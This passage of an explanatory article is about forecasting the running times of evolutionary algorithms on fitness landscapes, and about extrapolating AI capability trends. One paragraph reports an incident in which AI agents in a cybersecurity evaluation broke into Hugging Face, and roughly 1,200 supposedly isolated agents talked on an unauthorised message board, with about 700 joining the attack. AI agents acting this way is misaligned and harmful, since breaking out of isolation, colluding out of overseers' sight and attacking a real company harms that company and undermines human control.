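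For *n* = 100, the simple estimate *en* ln *n* is about 1,252 steps. *Probabilistic Analysis of the (1+1)-Evolutionary Algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2018) gives the smaller terms of the formula, which bring the average down to about 1,069. The simple estimate is 17% too high, mainly because a random string already has about fifty 1s and one step sometimes fixes several bits.

The forecast does not require simulating any mutations, and it does not predict the order in which the bits change. It also holds for any other target string if the algorithm counts positions that match the target instead of counting 1s.

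### Landscapes with distant peaks

The average depends on the fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible genome. When fitness is the number of 1s, every missing 1 is an improvement that is available immediately. Other landscapes have extremely long routes to the top. Horn, Goldberg and Deb (1994), in *Long Path Problems*, built one from a path through the strings of three bits:

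000, 001, 011, 111, 110

To get a path for five bits, put 00 in front of each of these strings, add 01110 as a bridge, and then go through the same strings backwards with 11 in front:

00000, 00001, 00011, 00111, 00110, 01110, 11110, 11111, 11011, 11001, 11000

Each repetition adds two bits and roughly doubles the path's length. Fitness rises along the path and is lower everywhere else. Strings that are not next to each other on the path differ in at least two bits, so a population that starts at the beginning and changes one bit at a time has to visit every string on it. With 99 bits, the path has about 1.7 × 10^15 strings, and at one step every 20 minutes, the population would need 64 billion years to reach the peak.

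Its progress is still easy to forecast, because the way the path is built lets a forecaster work out the string at any position in about 50 short steps. A long climb to the peak is therefore not evidence of computational irreducibility. The difficulty also depends on how mutation works. Flipping the first two bits can move the search from the first half of the path to the second, so an algorithm that sometimes flips two bits at once can take shortcuts.

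Kaznatcheev (2019) proved in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* that some fitness landscapes have a single peak that a population moving by single beneficial mutations cannot find in polynomial time. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can quickly find even a local peak, a genome that no single mutation improves. This second result depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about the difficulty of search problems.

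On a hard fitness landscape, a population in a stable environment can keep gaining fitness for any practical length of time, even though there are finitely many genomes. Biologists often assume that such a population will soon reach a local peak, which is wrong on these landscapes. Kaznatcheev connects this to long-term evolution experiments, in which fitness has kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. He leaves open how common hard landscapes are in nature.

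### A trend in AI capabilities

Extending a trend is another way to forecast an average, usually without proof. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the highest score was rising by about 15 points a year, based on data up to December 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so extending the trend gave about 166 for early September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167.

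The same trend did not predict what some AI agents did in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An index of test scores measures how well models do on the tests, so even a perfect forecast of it would not show whether agents will find a way to communicate or what they will then do.

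### Single runs and new conditions

Even a proven average is little help in predicting a single run. In the evolutionary algorithm with 100 bits, the running time has a standard deviation of roughly 350 steps, and about one run in fifty takes more than 2,000. A run is never certain to have finished by a given step, because at every step the copy may be no better than the original.

The proof also applies only to the landscape it was worked out for. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002), in *On the analysis of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm*, studied landscapes with a gap just below the peak. Suppose fitness is the number of 1s, as before, except that strings with 91 to 99 1s have a very low fitness. Until the string has ninety 1s, which takes around 300 steps, a typical run looks the same as on the original landscape. The algorithm can then improve only by flipping all ten remaining zeros at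 once and leaving the other 90 bits unchanged. The chance of this is about 4 × 10^−21 per step, so the average wait is about 2.5 × 10^20 steps. A forecaster who had watched only the first 300 steps would have had no reason to expect the run to take more than about another 800.
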